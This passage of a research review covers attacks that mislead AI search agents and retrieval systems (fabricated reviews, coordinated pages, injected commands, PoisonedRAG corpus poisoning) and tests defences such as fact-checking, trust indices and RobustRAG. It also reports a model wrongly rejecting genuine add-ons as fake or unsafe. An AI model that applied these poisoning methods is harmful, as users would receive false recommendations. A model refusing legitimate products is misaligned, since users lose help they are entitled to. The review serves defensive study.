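Adding more false reviews to a single page made much less difference. Zendel and colleagues found that on a page of 120 reviews, 4 false reviews succeeded in 74% of cases and 32 succeeded in 78%. This test covered one service and two models. The success rate with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was already above 90% in every version. With Grok 4.3, it rose from 52% for 4 false reviews to 64% for 32, after dipping to 40% for 16, so a moderate effect is still possible.

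The studies differ on whether position matters. In FORGE, one edited page at the top of the results fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases, but the same page in any lower position worked only 1 to 4% of the time. In SearchGEO, three agreeing pages succeeded with Gemini 3 Flash in 77% of cases at the top of the list, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom, and these differences are not statistically significant. Other results may easily outweigh a single page praising an unknown brand in fifth place, whereas three agreeing pages may stand out anywhere in a list of ten. SearchGEO also had only about 44 cases per position, too few to rule out a modest effect.

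### Differences between models

Three models that took part in both SearchGEO and FORGE got very different results.

| Model | SearchGEO | FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 13.3% |

The two tests rank the three models in opposite orders, so a developer who picked the safest model by one test would have picked the most vulnerable by the other.

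The tests differ in language, subject and scoring, and FORGE counts a brand that appears anywhere on the list of recommendations. The type of false page may also matter. In SearchGEO, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often said that the fabricated results might be coordinated and used the remaining results to answer. In a smaller part of FORGE, Luo and Chen replaced whole pages with fabricated reviews, which made 11 of the 12 models, all except Claude Sonnet 4.6, more likely to recommend the invented brand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may be good at noticing entirely fabricated pages but not genuine pages in which someone has changed a name.

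GPT-5.4-mini also did well in SearchGEO, at 0.8%, but it searched only 1.4 times per question on average, compared with 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models relied more on what they had learned in training. Such knowledge protects against false pages about familiar subjects but helps little with new products.

They tested this with add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. In each of ten scenarios, three fabricated pages recommended an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and gave the command to install it. In a wider set of 18 cases covering three assistants, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the fabricated add-ons and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16. Installing an unknown add-on can give a stranger access to the user's accounts, which could be much more serious than buying the wrong vitamin.

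### Whether the page reaches the model

All these success rates depend on the model receiving the false text. SearchGEO assumes that the attacker's pages reach the top of the search results, and its program sends the agent's first search for each question to the manipulated list. FORGE and SIREN also begin after the page has been retrieved. An attacker whose page ranks twentieth would usually fail because the model would not receive the page.

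Zendel and colleagues measured how retrieval affects the attack, using taxi and jeep-tour questions. They put two pages with false reviews into collections of nine or ten pages and had a search program choose one, three or five pages to give to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The attack succeeded in 98% of cases when the model received a page with false reviews directly, and in 30 to 57% when a keyword search chose the pages. With a dense retriever, which matches texts by meaning, it succeeded in 1 to 31%, mainly because that retriever seldom chose either page with false reviews unless it could return five pages.

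Even these collections were tiny compared with the web, and about a fifth of their pages contained false reviews. The experiment shows that the search step can greatly change the risk, but not how large the risk would be with a commercial search engine.

In the search results that Luo and Chen collected, the top result for 52% of questions was on a forum, blog or similar site where anyone can post. Posting on such sites is therefore a plausible route for attackers, although a stranger's post would not necessarily rank as high.

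When a user asks a browser assistant about the page on the screen, no search step protects them. Zendel and colleagues put one test page online, with only fictitious companies on it, and asked four assistants for a recommendation 20 times per attack. With false safety warnings on the page, Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's company every time, Perplexity's Comet 60% of the time and OpenAI's Codex browser 20%. With injected commands, Edge chose it 20% of the time, and Comet and the Codex browser never did. Brave's assistant chose it every time in both cases. The researchers wrote the page and tested only that one, so the percentages show how these products reacted to it, not their general error rates.

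### Telling the model to be sceptical

A developer can add a warning about unreliable sources to the model's instructions. Chen and colleagues tested a long warning based on OWASP's security advice. They instructed the model to rank sources by the quality of their evidence, check whether websites were authentic, require two or three independent sources for a claim, and treat all retrieved text as possibly hostile. The table gives the attack success rates with and without this warning.

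| Model | All manipulations, without | All manipulations, with | Pages citing one another, without | Pages citing one another, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 61.4% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

The prompt cut the success rate of hidden facts against Gemini 3 Flash from 18.2% to zero, but it did nothing against pages that cited one another. Three fabricated pages can seem to meet a requirement for two or three independent sources, and the model could not reliably tell who had written them.

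Zendel and colleagues got much better results with a narrower instruction, which told the model not to rule out a company because of a safety claim unless independent sources confirmed it. Across three models and three travel services, the success rate of false safety warnings fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The models still mentioned the warnings in 98% of answers, but they rarely rejected the honest companies because of them.

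This test may have favoured the instruction, because the false reviews followed a common template and the instruction tells the model to distrust accounts that closely resemble one another. The attackers did not adapt to the instruction. The researchers did not measure what happens to true warnings. A buyer who honestly reports that a filter leaks lead would also have to wait for someone else to confirm it.

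In FORGE, a prompt urging scepticism raised the rate of recommending invented brands by 24 percentage points on average for the six proprietary models, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two filters based on consensus reduced the rate, but they also suppressed 52 to 79% of legitimate recommendations. Ranking pages by credibility helped every model, but removed only about a sixth of the invented brands. The effect of a warning evidently depends on its wording and on the attack, so a developer has to test the exact prompt with the exact model.

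Asking a model to review its own answer may not help much either. In SearchGEO's consumer software cases, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answers, and compared these ratings with those of GPT-5.4-mini, which was not told whether an attack had taken place. When an attack had succeeded, the models rated their own answers 0.61 out of 1 on average, while GPT-5.4-mini rated them 0.30. The two ratings were nearly the same when the attack had failed, so the models overrated their answers mainly when those answers needed correcting.

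### Rejecting genuine products

A model could resist every false recommendation by never recommending anything unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues found signs of this in Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model that resisted every attack in SearchGEO. When they gave it the ten OpenClaw scenarios with unmanipulated search results, it wrongly told the user in eight of them that OpenClaw or its add-ons were fake or unsafe. It gave no useful answer in any of the ten, while GPT-5.4-mini gave one in all of them.

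The task's risk seems to be part of the cause. When the researchers changed four scenarios so that the add-on only read information, for example, summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, Claude's rate of wrongful rejection fell from 80% to zero, but it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. Claude also made no wrongful rejections in three questions about another assistant, Hermes Agent, or in eight about ordinary developer tools, so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

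Ten scenarios about one product reveal a gap in the main test. The model's perfect score there counts only the false products it declined to recommend, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar water filter would get the same score. The ten scenarios can't establish how often Claude rejects genuine products in general.

### Misleading passages without an attacker

People also mislead AI systems by accident. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) tested whether retrieved passages could make a model abandon a correct answer. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text to answer from. The test used two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

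Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 questions correctly and Llama answered 49. Yigit-Sert then asked the questions again with three short passages each. The genuine passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones in the style of an encyclopaedia. For the questions each model first answered correctly, the table gives the share it then got wrong.

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
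| Three genuine | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two genuine, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One genuine, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The false passages had a clear effect. In one example, a model correctly put the number of neurons in the human brain at about 86 billion, then changed its answer to 97 billion after reading them. But most of the errors occurred even with genuine passages. For GPT-4o, the percentages correspond to 28 wrong answers with three genuine passages and 42 with three false ones, only 14 more.

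Given ordinary Wikipedia text, GPT-4o gave answers that were counted as wrong on more than a third of the questions it knew, but the experiment's design doesn't show that the text misled it. A search program chose the passages, and nobody checked that they contained the answer. The prompt told the model to use them, and an answer counted as wrong if it left out the correct fact, even if it said nothing false.

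The study's confidence ratings suggest that many of the errors were of this harmless kind. Yigit-Sert rated each wrong answer 0 if it was hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.607 points higher with three false passages than with three genuine ones. Since the maximum is 2, the wrong answers with genuine passages averaged at most 0.393, so at least 60% of them were hedged. Irrelevant or incomplete text often seems to have prevented a correct answer without producing a confident false one.

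This study is small, and a single author judged the answers by hand. It is the only one of the five that includes errors from text nobody had tampered with, though the passages were not chosen for being accurate yet misleading. To measure the danger of the wrong-certificate page, researchers would need accurate pages that omit a fact the user needs, and the same pages with that fact restored. They could then compare how often the model recommends the wrong filter with each version.

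## Experiments with fact-checking retrieved claims

Unlike a prompt that urges scepticism, fact-checking can give a model new facts about the page it is reading, because the system takes a claim from the page and looks for evidence elsewhere. Schlichtkrull argues that agents should do this as a security measure, using methods from automated fact-checking, a field in which researchers build programs to imitate the work of organisations such as Full Fact and FactCheck.org.

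### The five steps

Schlichtkrull's proposal has five steps.

1. Choose the claims worth checking. Each check costs time and money, so an agent can skip claims that matter little or that it already has good reason to accept. Researchers have trained models to rank claims by how much they need checking and to drop those too vague to test.
2. Search for evidence. False claims often recur, so the agent can start with a database of published fact-checks. Researchers treat this as cheating in their own tests, because a new claim may have no fact-check yet, but an agent has no reason to avoid it.
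3. Examine who is speaking. A second search covers the source's record and reliability. Automated fact-checkers have traditionally left this step out.
4. Decide. The usual verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The last one includes cherry-picking, which means citing only the facts that favour one side.
5. Report the decision. The agent tells the user which sources it believed and why.

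A fact-checking report can do harm if readers respond to it badly. Wei and colleagues cite a study in which, under some conditions, fact-checks from language models made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes a simple but working system that covers both the search and the decision. The system cuts the available documents into passages of about 2,000 characters and finds the 40 closest in meaning to the claim. From these it picks ten that are close to the claim but differ from one another. A language model receives the ten passages with the text around them, up to 60,000 characters in total. The model writes up to ten questions that a fact-checker would ask, answers them from the passages and gives a source for each answer. It also rates how well each of the four verdicts fits, from 1 to 5, and the system chooses the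 one with the highest rating.

### Natural language inference

To decide, the system has to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI). The first text is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if anyone who accepts the premise has to accept the hypothesis too, and contradicts it if the two can't both be true. In all other cases the pair is neutral. Take the hypothesis "The laboratory found that this filter removes almost all the lead":

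| Premise | Relation |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's report says that the filter removed 99% of the lead | Entailment |
| The laboratory has never tested this filter | Contradiction |
| The laboratory tests water filters for many companies | Neutral |

An NLI model gives a probability for each relation. It doesn't test whether the premise is true, so if the seller repeats the claim on a second website, that page also entails the hypothesis.

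NLI models also make mistakes. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that one model gave a contradiction score of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to texts about something else. Long documents are another difficulty. The organisers of AVeriTeC, a contest for automated fact-checkers, used an NLI model to test whether contestants' answers followed from the documents they cited. For most teams, the model labelled about 80% of the pairs neutral. The organisers then read 20 pairs labelled neutral or contradictory from each of the four best systems and found that the document did support the answer in most of them, from 12 of 20 for one system to all 20 for the winner (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The winner's documents averaged over 4,000 words, while the premises in a standard NLI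 test average about 50. Most contestants left the final verdict to a general language model.

### Fact-checking two of the water filter pages

The five steps lead to different verdicts on the invented-test page and the wrong-certificate page.

| Step | Invented test | Wrong certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a claim | A laboratory found that the filter removes almost all the lead | The filter has NSF/ANSI 42 certification |
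| Search | The laboratory's published results and registers of certified filters | The certifier's register |
| Examine the source | The seller profits if people believe it | The seller profits if people believe it |
| Decide | Refuted if the laboratory denies the test, otherwise not enough evidence | Supported |
| Report | The agent found no independent record of the test | The certificate is genuine |

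The most likely verdict on the invented test is "not enough evidence", because few people would write about a test that never took place. That verdict can still help a buyer, as long as the agent passes it on.

The check on the wrong-certificate page reaches the correct verdict but makes matters worse, because the agent can now tell the user that it has verified the certificate. To catch the problem, the agent has to use the user's question as well as the page to decide what to check, and so check whether the certificate covers lead. EPA's guide shows that it doesn't, so the agent could search the register for NSF/ANSI 53 certification before recommending or rejecting the filter.

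### What models do with good evidence

Schlichtkrull tested whether a fact-check changes a model's behaviour. He used 60 scenarios, ten each on finance, healthcare, law, politics, charity and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted them, and he edited them for plausibility. In each scenario, a model is helping a user with a task and has found a single misleading document, such as an advertisement for an investment scheme with returns of 8 to 12% a month. The model has to answer yes or no, with a brief explanation, to whether it should pass the information on to the user. The vulnerability rate is the share of documents the model passes on.

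Each of 19 models answered under four conditions: with the document alone, with a sentence refuting it, with a critical note about its source, and with both the sentence and the note. The table shows results for seven models and the average for all 19.

| Model | Document alone | With a refutation | With a source warning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
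| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.0% | 20.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of 19 models | 87.7% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

Schlichtkrull reports an average of 88.6% without protection, slightly above the average of the 19 published results. The models relayed 189 of the 190 charity appeals, compared with 138 of 190 healthcare documents and 133 of 190 finance documents. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected every healthcare document and accepted every charity appeal.

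The source warnings worked better than the refutations. This may be because a warning casts doubt on everything in the document, while a refutation disputes a claim that a model may still reasonably give the user alongside the correction. The experiment doesn't establish whether this is the reason. For a real agent, source warnings may be harder to obtain than refutations, since many small sellers have no public record to examine.

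All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that answered "no" every time would have had a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama in the test, did very well once it had a warning. Schlichtkrull concludes from this and similar cases that bigger models are not better at judging sources. That may be right, but the small model could also tend to reject anything that comes with a warning. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test honest documents with unfair warnings attached. Such a test would also show whether an attacker could suppress a competitor's page by planting a false fact-check of it.

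Schlichtkrull also gave Grok 3 its official instructions from the social network X, which include advice such as "do not blindly trust sources". The rate without evidence fell from 91.7% to 65.0%. It was 70.0% when he removed only the lines of advice, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the instructions. The advice helped more when the model was also given a refutation, lowering the rate from about 34% to 23%.

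### Why so many documents got through

An average near 88% is far higher than the 13.4% in SearchGEO, where agents received fabricated pages among real search results. The main difference is probably that Schlichtkrull's models had only one document and nothing to compare it with. If they rejected it, they had nothing to give the user, whereas a model in SearchGEO that rejected the fabricated page could recommend something from the other results.

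The two studies also count different things. SearchGEO counted only recommendations of the attacker's product, while Schlichtkrull counted every "yes", and a model might say yes to let the user judge an offer, perhaps with a caution in the explanation. A research agent would normally then write a summary, in which it could still criticise the document or give more weight to others. The 88% therefore measures how often a misleading document passes the first selection, and the share of users who end up with bad advice could be much lower.

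Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings himself, and the prompt introduced them as fact-checking information that the model had found. The improvement from 88% to 5% is what a model can achieve when someone gives it correct and relevant evidence, which an agent on the web has to find first.

### Accuracy on real claims

Schlichtkrull acknowledges this limit and says that the best fact-checking systems correctly verify 60 to 65% of real claims. His source is the first AVeriTeC contest, held in 2024. The contest's claims come from articles by professional fact-checkers, and a system scores on a claim only if it reaches the right verdict and retrieves adequate evidence. Only the winner of the 21 systems reached the range he cites, with 63%. The runner-up scored 57% and the third-placed system 50%.

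The same systems do better when scored on verdicts alone. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 72.4% accuracy for the 2024 winner and 75.2% for the runner-up on a separate set of 500 AVeriTeC claims. But 61% of those claims were false, because fact-checkers mostly write about claims they suspect, so a program that called every claim refuted would have scored 61%. The 63% may also be somewhat too high, because the organisers found that the documents they had supplied for some claims included published fact-checks of those claims.

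In 2025, the organisers allowed only models that anyone can download, on a single graphics processor, with an average limit of one minute per claim. They also changed how they scored evidence. A language model now splits the evidence that human annotators had collected into separate facts and counts how many of them the system's own evidence supports:

recall = reference facts supported by the system's evidence / all reference facts

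In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), systems earned credit for a correct verdict only if their evidence recall was above 0.5. Ullrich and Drchal's winning system scored 33.2% and took 54 seconds per claim. The fastest system took 7 seconds per claim and scored 20.5%, about the same as the organisers' baseline.

In 2025 the claims were newer, the models smaller and the scoring different, so the fall from 63% to 33% doesn't mean that fact-checkers got worse. By the 2024 scoring method, the 2025 winner would have scored 41% and the baseline 50%, which reverses their order. When the organisers replaced the winning system's small model with GPT-4o, the score dropped to 26.9%. They hadn't adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this doesn't show that larger models don't help, but model size alone seems unlikely to explain the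 fall between 2024 and 2025.

Under this scoring, a system can prove a claim false and still get no credit because its evidence differs from the annotators'. In 2025, human raters found that nearly 80% of the evidence samples were mostly or very relevant to the claim, but that about 40% covered little or none of the annotators' evidence.

The 2026 contest used claims that combine text with an image, such as a real photograph with a false caption. The winner scored 54.6%, according to Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *The Automated Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. Ullrich and Drchal came third with 35% and published their costs in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026). One call to GPT-5.1 cost 1.3 cents per claim on average, and a reverse image search cost 0.3 cents. Downloading the pages it found added up to about 5 cents per image, though free software could do this.

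| Contest | Claims | Evidence needed for credit | Best score | Time or cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Text | Word-overlap score of at least 0.25 | 63% | No limit |
| 2025 | Text | More than half the reference facts | 33% | 54 seconds on one graphics processor |
| 2026 | Text and image | Evidence score of at least 0.3 | 55% | About 1.6 to 7 cents (third-placed system) |

These scores don't form a trend, because the tasks and rules changed each time. False claims made up 95% of the 2026 training set, so Ullrich and Drchal warn that the score is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use. On the web, an agent would meet a much higher share of true claims. In both their papers, they also say their system should assist an informed user, not replace a human fact-checker.

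### The verdicts that the water filter pages need

The right verdict on the invented test is probably "not enough evidence". In the 2025 contest, no system scored above 10% on claims with that verdict, and the average was 3%. The average was 2% on claims with the verdict of conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Of the contest's 1,000 claims, only about 42 had the first verdict and about 17 had the second, but the 2024 results were similar, with averages of 6% for both.

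The contest may have encouraged this weakness. About two-thirds of the claims were false, so systems scored better if they favoured "refuted". Some teams stopped their systems from giving the two rare verdicts at all, one of them after finding that its model chose them too often. A developer who uses a contest system in an agent should check that it can still report that the evidence is insufficient.

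Human raters also gave their own verdicts on samples of the systems' evidence. Where the raters thought the evidence was insufficient, the 2025 systems had called the claim refuted 41% of the time and supported 30% of the time. An agent that makes the same error might tell the user that the laboratory test is real, or that the seller made it up, without enough evidence for either conclusion.

The winner also struggled with numerical claims, scoring 17% on them compared with 40% on claims about events and properties. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that the new scoring widened this gap, but a claim about the percentage of lead removed is numerical and so belongs to the harder group.

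### Finding the evidence

A small test by the AVeriTeC organisers suggests how often a search would find the kind of evidence that Schlichtkrull supplied. They counted how many of 20 claims each search method found complete evidence for.

| Search method | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| Search for the claim itself | 6 of 20 |
| Search with questions from a language model | 9 of 20 |
| Search with questions from human annotators | 16 of 20 |
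| All the organisers' queries together | 19 of 20 |

The last method used the annotators' questions and answers, which an agent wouldn't have. The second method is the closest to what an agent would do. With only 20 claims, the difference between 6 and 9 could be chance, and the question-writing model was an early one, so a current model might do better. The gap between 9 and 16 suggests that fact-checking depends heavily on asking the right question. Checking the wrong-certificate page depends on this almost entirely.

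The contests avoid much of this difficulty. The organisers give contestants about a thousand web addresses per claim, including those of the annotators' evidence. In 2024, contestants could search the web instead, and the best system that did so scored 48% and came fifth.

### A trust score for retrieved text

Giri and colleagues tried a cheaper approach that needs no outside search. Their system compares the retrieved documents with one another and with the model's answer, then combines the results in a trust index between 0 and 1:

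T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F, the factuality score, measures how strongly the documents entail the answer, according to an NLI model. C measures how well the documents agree. P estimates the probability that someone has tampered with the documents by combining five signals: suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within a document, contradictions between documents, and a document whose meaning is far from that of the rest. The system flags the result if T is below 0.5.

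With these weights, P can lower T by at most 0.25, so a result could pass even when tampering was almost certain. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply T by a further factor when P is above 0.7:

d = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.7) / 0.3

If T is 0.59 and P is 0.9, d is about 0.73 and the final score is 0.43, so the system flags the result.

They tested the index on questions from TruthfulQA with short documents that contained the correct answers. In each run they asked 50 questions with clean documents, then asked the same questions after altering 30% of the documents, so about 15 in 100 cases were altered. The results below are for answers from Llama 3.3 70B.

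| Alteration | Share caught |
|---|---|
| An added command | 100% |
| An added statement that contradicts the document | 53% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% |
| A mixture of all four | 40% |

On the mixture, the system was right in 91 of 100 cases and raised no false alarms, while a system that accepted everything would have been right in 85. With only 15 altered cases, the true detection rate for the mixture could be from about 20% to 64%. The results also include cases where the search never retrieved the altered document, so they may understate what the system can do.

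The system did best on added commands, which pattern scanners can also catch, and one of its five signals is a search for override phrases. It missed every swapped name and number, the alteration closest to the invented test, because F in the formula is high when the documents support the answer, and a false document supports an answer that repeats it. Suppose F is 0.9 for the invented-test page and C is 0.8 because no other document mentions the test. With P at 0.32, about what Giri and colleagues measured for swapped facts, T is 0.36 + 0.28 + 0.17 = 0.81, and the page passes easily.

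Giri and colleagues tested the parts of the index separately. F alone caught nothing. P alone caught 53% of the altered cases, but one in five of its flags was wrong. The full index caught fewer altered cases than P but avoided false alarms.

The results also depend on the model that writes the answers. With Qwen 3.5 35B, accuracy fell to about 70% because the model's cautious phrasing lowered F even when the answer was correct. Fitting a threshold to each model recovered some of the loss. On FEVER, a large collection of claims that researchers wrote from Wikipedia, the system was right 73% of the time, 12 points below a baseline that accepts everything. The system's average scores for clean and altered cases differed by only 0.035.

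In another test, with 40 rules for writing secure software, the system caught 58% of the swapped facts, apparently because the altered names and values clashed with other rules. It caught none of the contradictions or misleading qualifiers, and most of its flags on swapped facts were false alarms. Comparing documents can therefore expose a changed fact when other documents cover the same point, but Giri and colleagues conclude that catching the rest would take outside knowledge. The checks added 14.7 seconds per question on an ordinary processor, and the researchers expect a graphics processor to cut that to less than 2 seconds.

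### When there is no evidence yet

People give most to disaster charities immediately after the disaster, before journalists or regulators have had time to investigate new appeals. A fake charity can exploit that interval, but an honest one set up the same morning has no better record, so the right verdict for both is "not enough evidence".

Schlichtkrull mentions two methods that the US Federal Trade Commission found effective against fraudulent appeals: finding out who is behind the campaign, and running a reverse image search on its photographs. Current fact-checkers are weak at both. Ullrich and Drchal's image search often returned nothing for graphic pictures, which are common after disasters, and their software couldn't read many of the social media posts the search did find.

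### Planted evidence and trusted sources

The contests measure accuracy when nobody is trying to mislead the fact-checker. An agent may have to look for evidence with the same search engine that returned the misleading page, and an attacker who got one page into its results can try to add others. Wei and colleagues review studies in which attackers fabricated supporting evidence, and others in which they kept reliable evidence out of the results. Planted instructions can also sway the fact-checking model, as they can any model used as a judge.

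Giving more weight to established sources makes it harder to plant false claims, but it also introduces bias. Schlichtkrull cites a study in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than those from female sources, and he expects the same bias in the data that researchers use to build fact-checkers. Small companies are at a similar disadvantage. If a new manufacturer paid for a genuine laboratory test but nobody has written about it, the agent will find as little support for that test as for the invented one.

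### Claims that a fact-check can't settle

Some claims are neither true nor false when the agent reads them. One example is the ticket seller's promise to refund 90% of the price after three days, since no evidence about the refund exists until then. Financial fraudsters may also impersonate a trusted company, or deal honestly for months to build a reputation before they take the money. For such cases, Schlichtkrull suggests estimating the risk of trusting the source. The agent could then refuse to pay in advance without deciding whether the seller is lying.

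Claims can also mislead by being true but selective. AVeriTeC includes a politician's statement that the United States had reduced its greenhouse emissions in previous years. Emissions did fall between 2007 and 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, so the annotators labelled the statement as conflicting or cherry-picked. A fact-checker can find this omission by comparing the claim with the emissions data. To find what is misleading about the wrong-certificate page, it would also need the user's question. AVeriTeC gives systems a claim, its date and its speaker, but no user question, so even a perfect score on it wouldn't show that a system could protect someone who asked about lead.

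## Experiments with comparing sources

An agent that has fetched ten pages about water filters can compare them before it searches for anything else. If nine pages agree and the tenth contradicts them, the tenth is suspect. Comparing the pages is usually faster than looking for new evidence about each claim, but it works only if most of the pages that answer the question are right and they did not all get the answer from the same source.

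### PoisonedRAG

Researchers usually test these methods on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer to it, then adds texts to a collection that the system searches, for example by editing Wikipedia. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants the system to name Tim Cook when someone asks who runs OpenAI.

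Each planted text has two parts. One part resembles the question, so that the search program ranks the text highly. The other part supports the wrong answer, so that the model repeats it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attack fails unless both parts work, because a text that the system never retrieves can't change the answer. The attacker can have a language model write several versions for the same question. A planted text needs no command, so PoisonedRAG is an attack by content.

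### Answering from one passage at a time

An ordinary system gives the model all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can affect how the model uses the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method that keeps the passages apart.

1. The system divides the passages into groups, by default with one passage in each.
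2. It asks the model the user's question once for each group, showing only that group's text. The model may answer "I don't know".
3. It combines the separate answers with a rule that limits how much any one of them can count.

For a multiple-choice question, the answer is chosen by majority vote. Free-text answers can't simply be counted, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It then discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the rest, without the passages. A keyword counts only once per answer, so a false passage can't gain influence by repeating it.

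Another version combines the answers while the model writes them. For each new token, the model calculates a set of probabilities from each passage, and the system adds up each candidate token's probabilities and picks the one with the highest total. If the top two totals are too close, the system can use the token the model would have chosen without any passages. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so one false passage can shift a token's total by at most 1.

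### The guarantee, with five passages

Suppose the system retrieves k passages and an attacker controls k′ of them. The other k − k′ passages are beyond the attacker's reach. Let v₁ be the number of these honest passages that vote for the leading answer and v₂ the number that vote for the runner-up. The majority vote is safe if

v₁ − v₂ > k′

The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, which is too few to overtake the leader. This holds whatever the false passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

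For example, five passages might address whether NSF/ANSI 53 or NSF/ANSI 42 covers dissolved lead. The honest passages all correctly give 53, and the false ones all give 42.

| False passages | Votes for 53 | Votes for 42 | Result | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 53 | Yes, because 4 > 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 53 | Yes, because 3 > 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 42 | No, because 2 < 3 |

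With three false passages, the vote gives the user the wrong standard. Xiang and colleagues regard this limit as unavoidable, since a person who had only the same passages could not find the right answer either.

Honest passages count only if they answer the question. If only two do, two false passages would be enough to force a tie. This is a realistic worry. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for three sets of questions and found that on average only 19 to 31% of the documents contained the correct answer word for word, which would be two or three out of ten results. They collected only the short extracts that Google displays, so full pages would probably contain the answer more often.

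### RobustRAG's results

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten Google results per question, one of them false. They call an answer certifiably correct if it stays correct whatever the false passage contains. On multiple-choice questions about the news, 69 to 71% of answers met this standard, depending on the model, compared with 26 to 38% on questions with short written answers.

These percentages are minimums, and the method did better against actual attacks. The table shows how the keyword version did against PoisonedRAG, with 100 questions in each row. RealtimeQA contains questions about the news, and Natural Questions contains real Google searches.

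| Model and questions | Correct, no defence | Correct, RobustRAG | Attacker's answer, no defence | Attacker's answer, RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 16% | 72% | 80% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 41% | 64% | 37% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 9% | 64% | 76% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 33% | 55% | 38% | 9% |

Some attacks still worked, possibly because too few passages had yielded answers. In these tests, a keyword was kept if it appeared in at least a fifth of the answers, or in three answers once there were 15 or more. With only five answers, one was enough to meet the threshold, so a false keyword from a single passage reached the final step.

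On short questions without an attack, RobustRAG usually reduced accuracy only slightly. Mistral answered 69% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly with no defence, 71% with the keyword version and 62% with the token version. The quality of longer answers fell more, because a list of keywords omits most of the passages' content. When Mistral wrote short biographies, a model judge scored them 78 out of 100 with no defence, 65 with the keyword version and 71 with the token version. RobustRAG also took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

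### Finding the largest group that agrees

ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, keeps whole documents instead of reducing them to keywords. It still begins by asking the model for a separate answer from each document, and it drops the documents that yield "I don't know". An NLI model then checks every pair of answers for a contradiction. The system looks for the largest group of documents in which no two answers contradict each other and gives the model only that group. If two groups are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked search results.

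In the five-passage example, the four honest passages form the largest group because the one false passage contradicts them. If three of the five were false and agreed with each other, they would form the largest group instead. But if those three each gave a different wrong answer, the two honest passages would be the largest group, so separate mistakes do less damage than coordinated false claims.

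The method selects exactly the honest documents if they are in the majority, the NLI model never makes a mistake, all the honest answers agree, and every false answer contradicts every honest one. Shen and colleagues also proved a weaker result for an imperfect NLI model. If at most a fifth of the documents are false, the chance of admitting one shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows.

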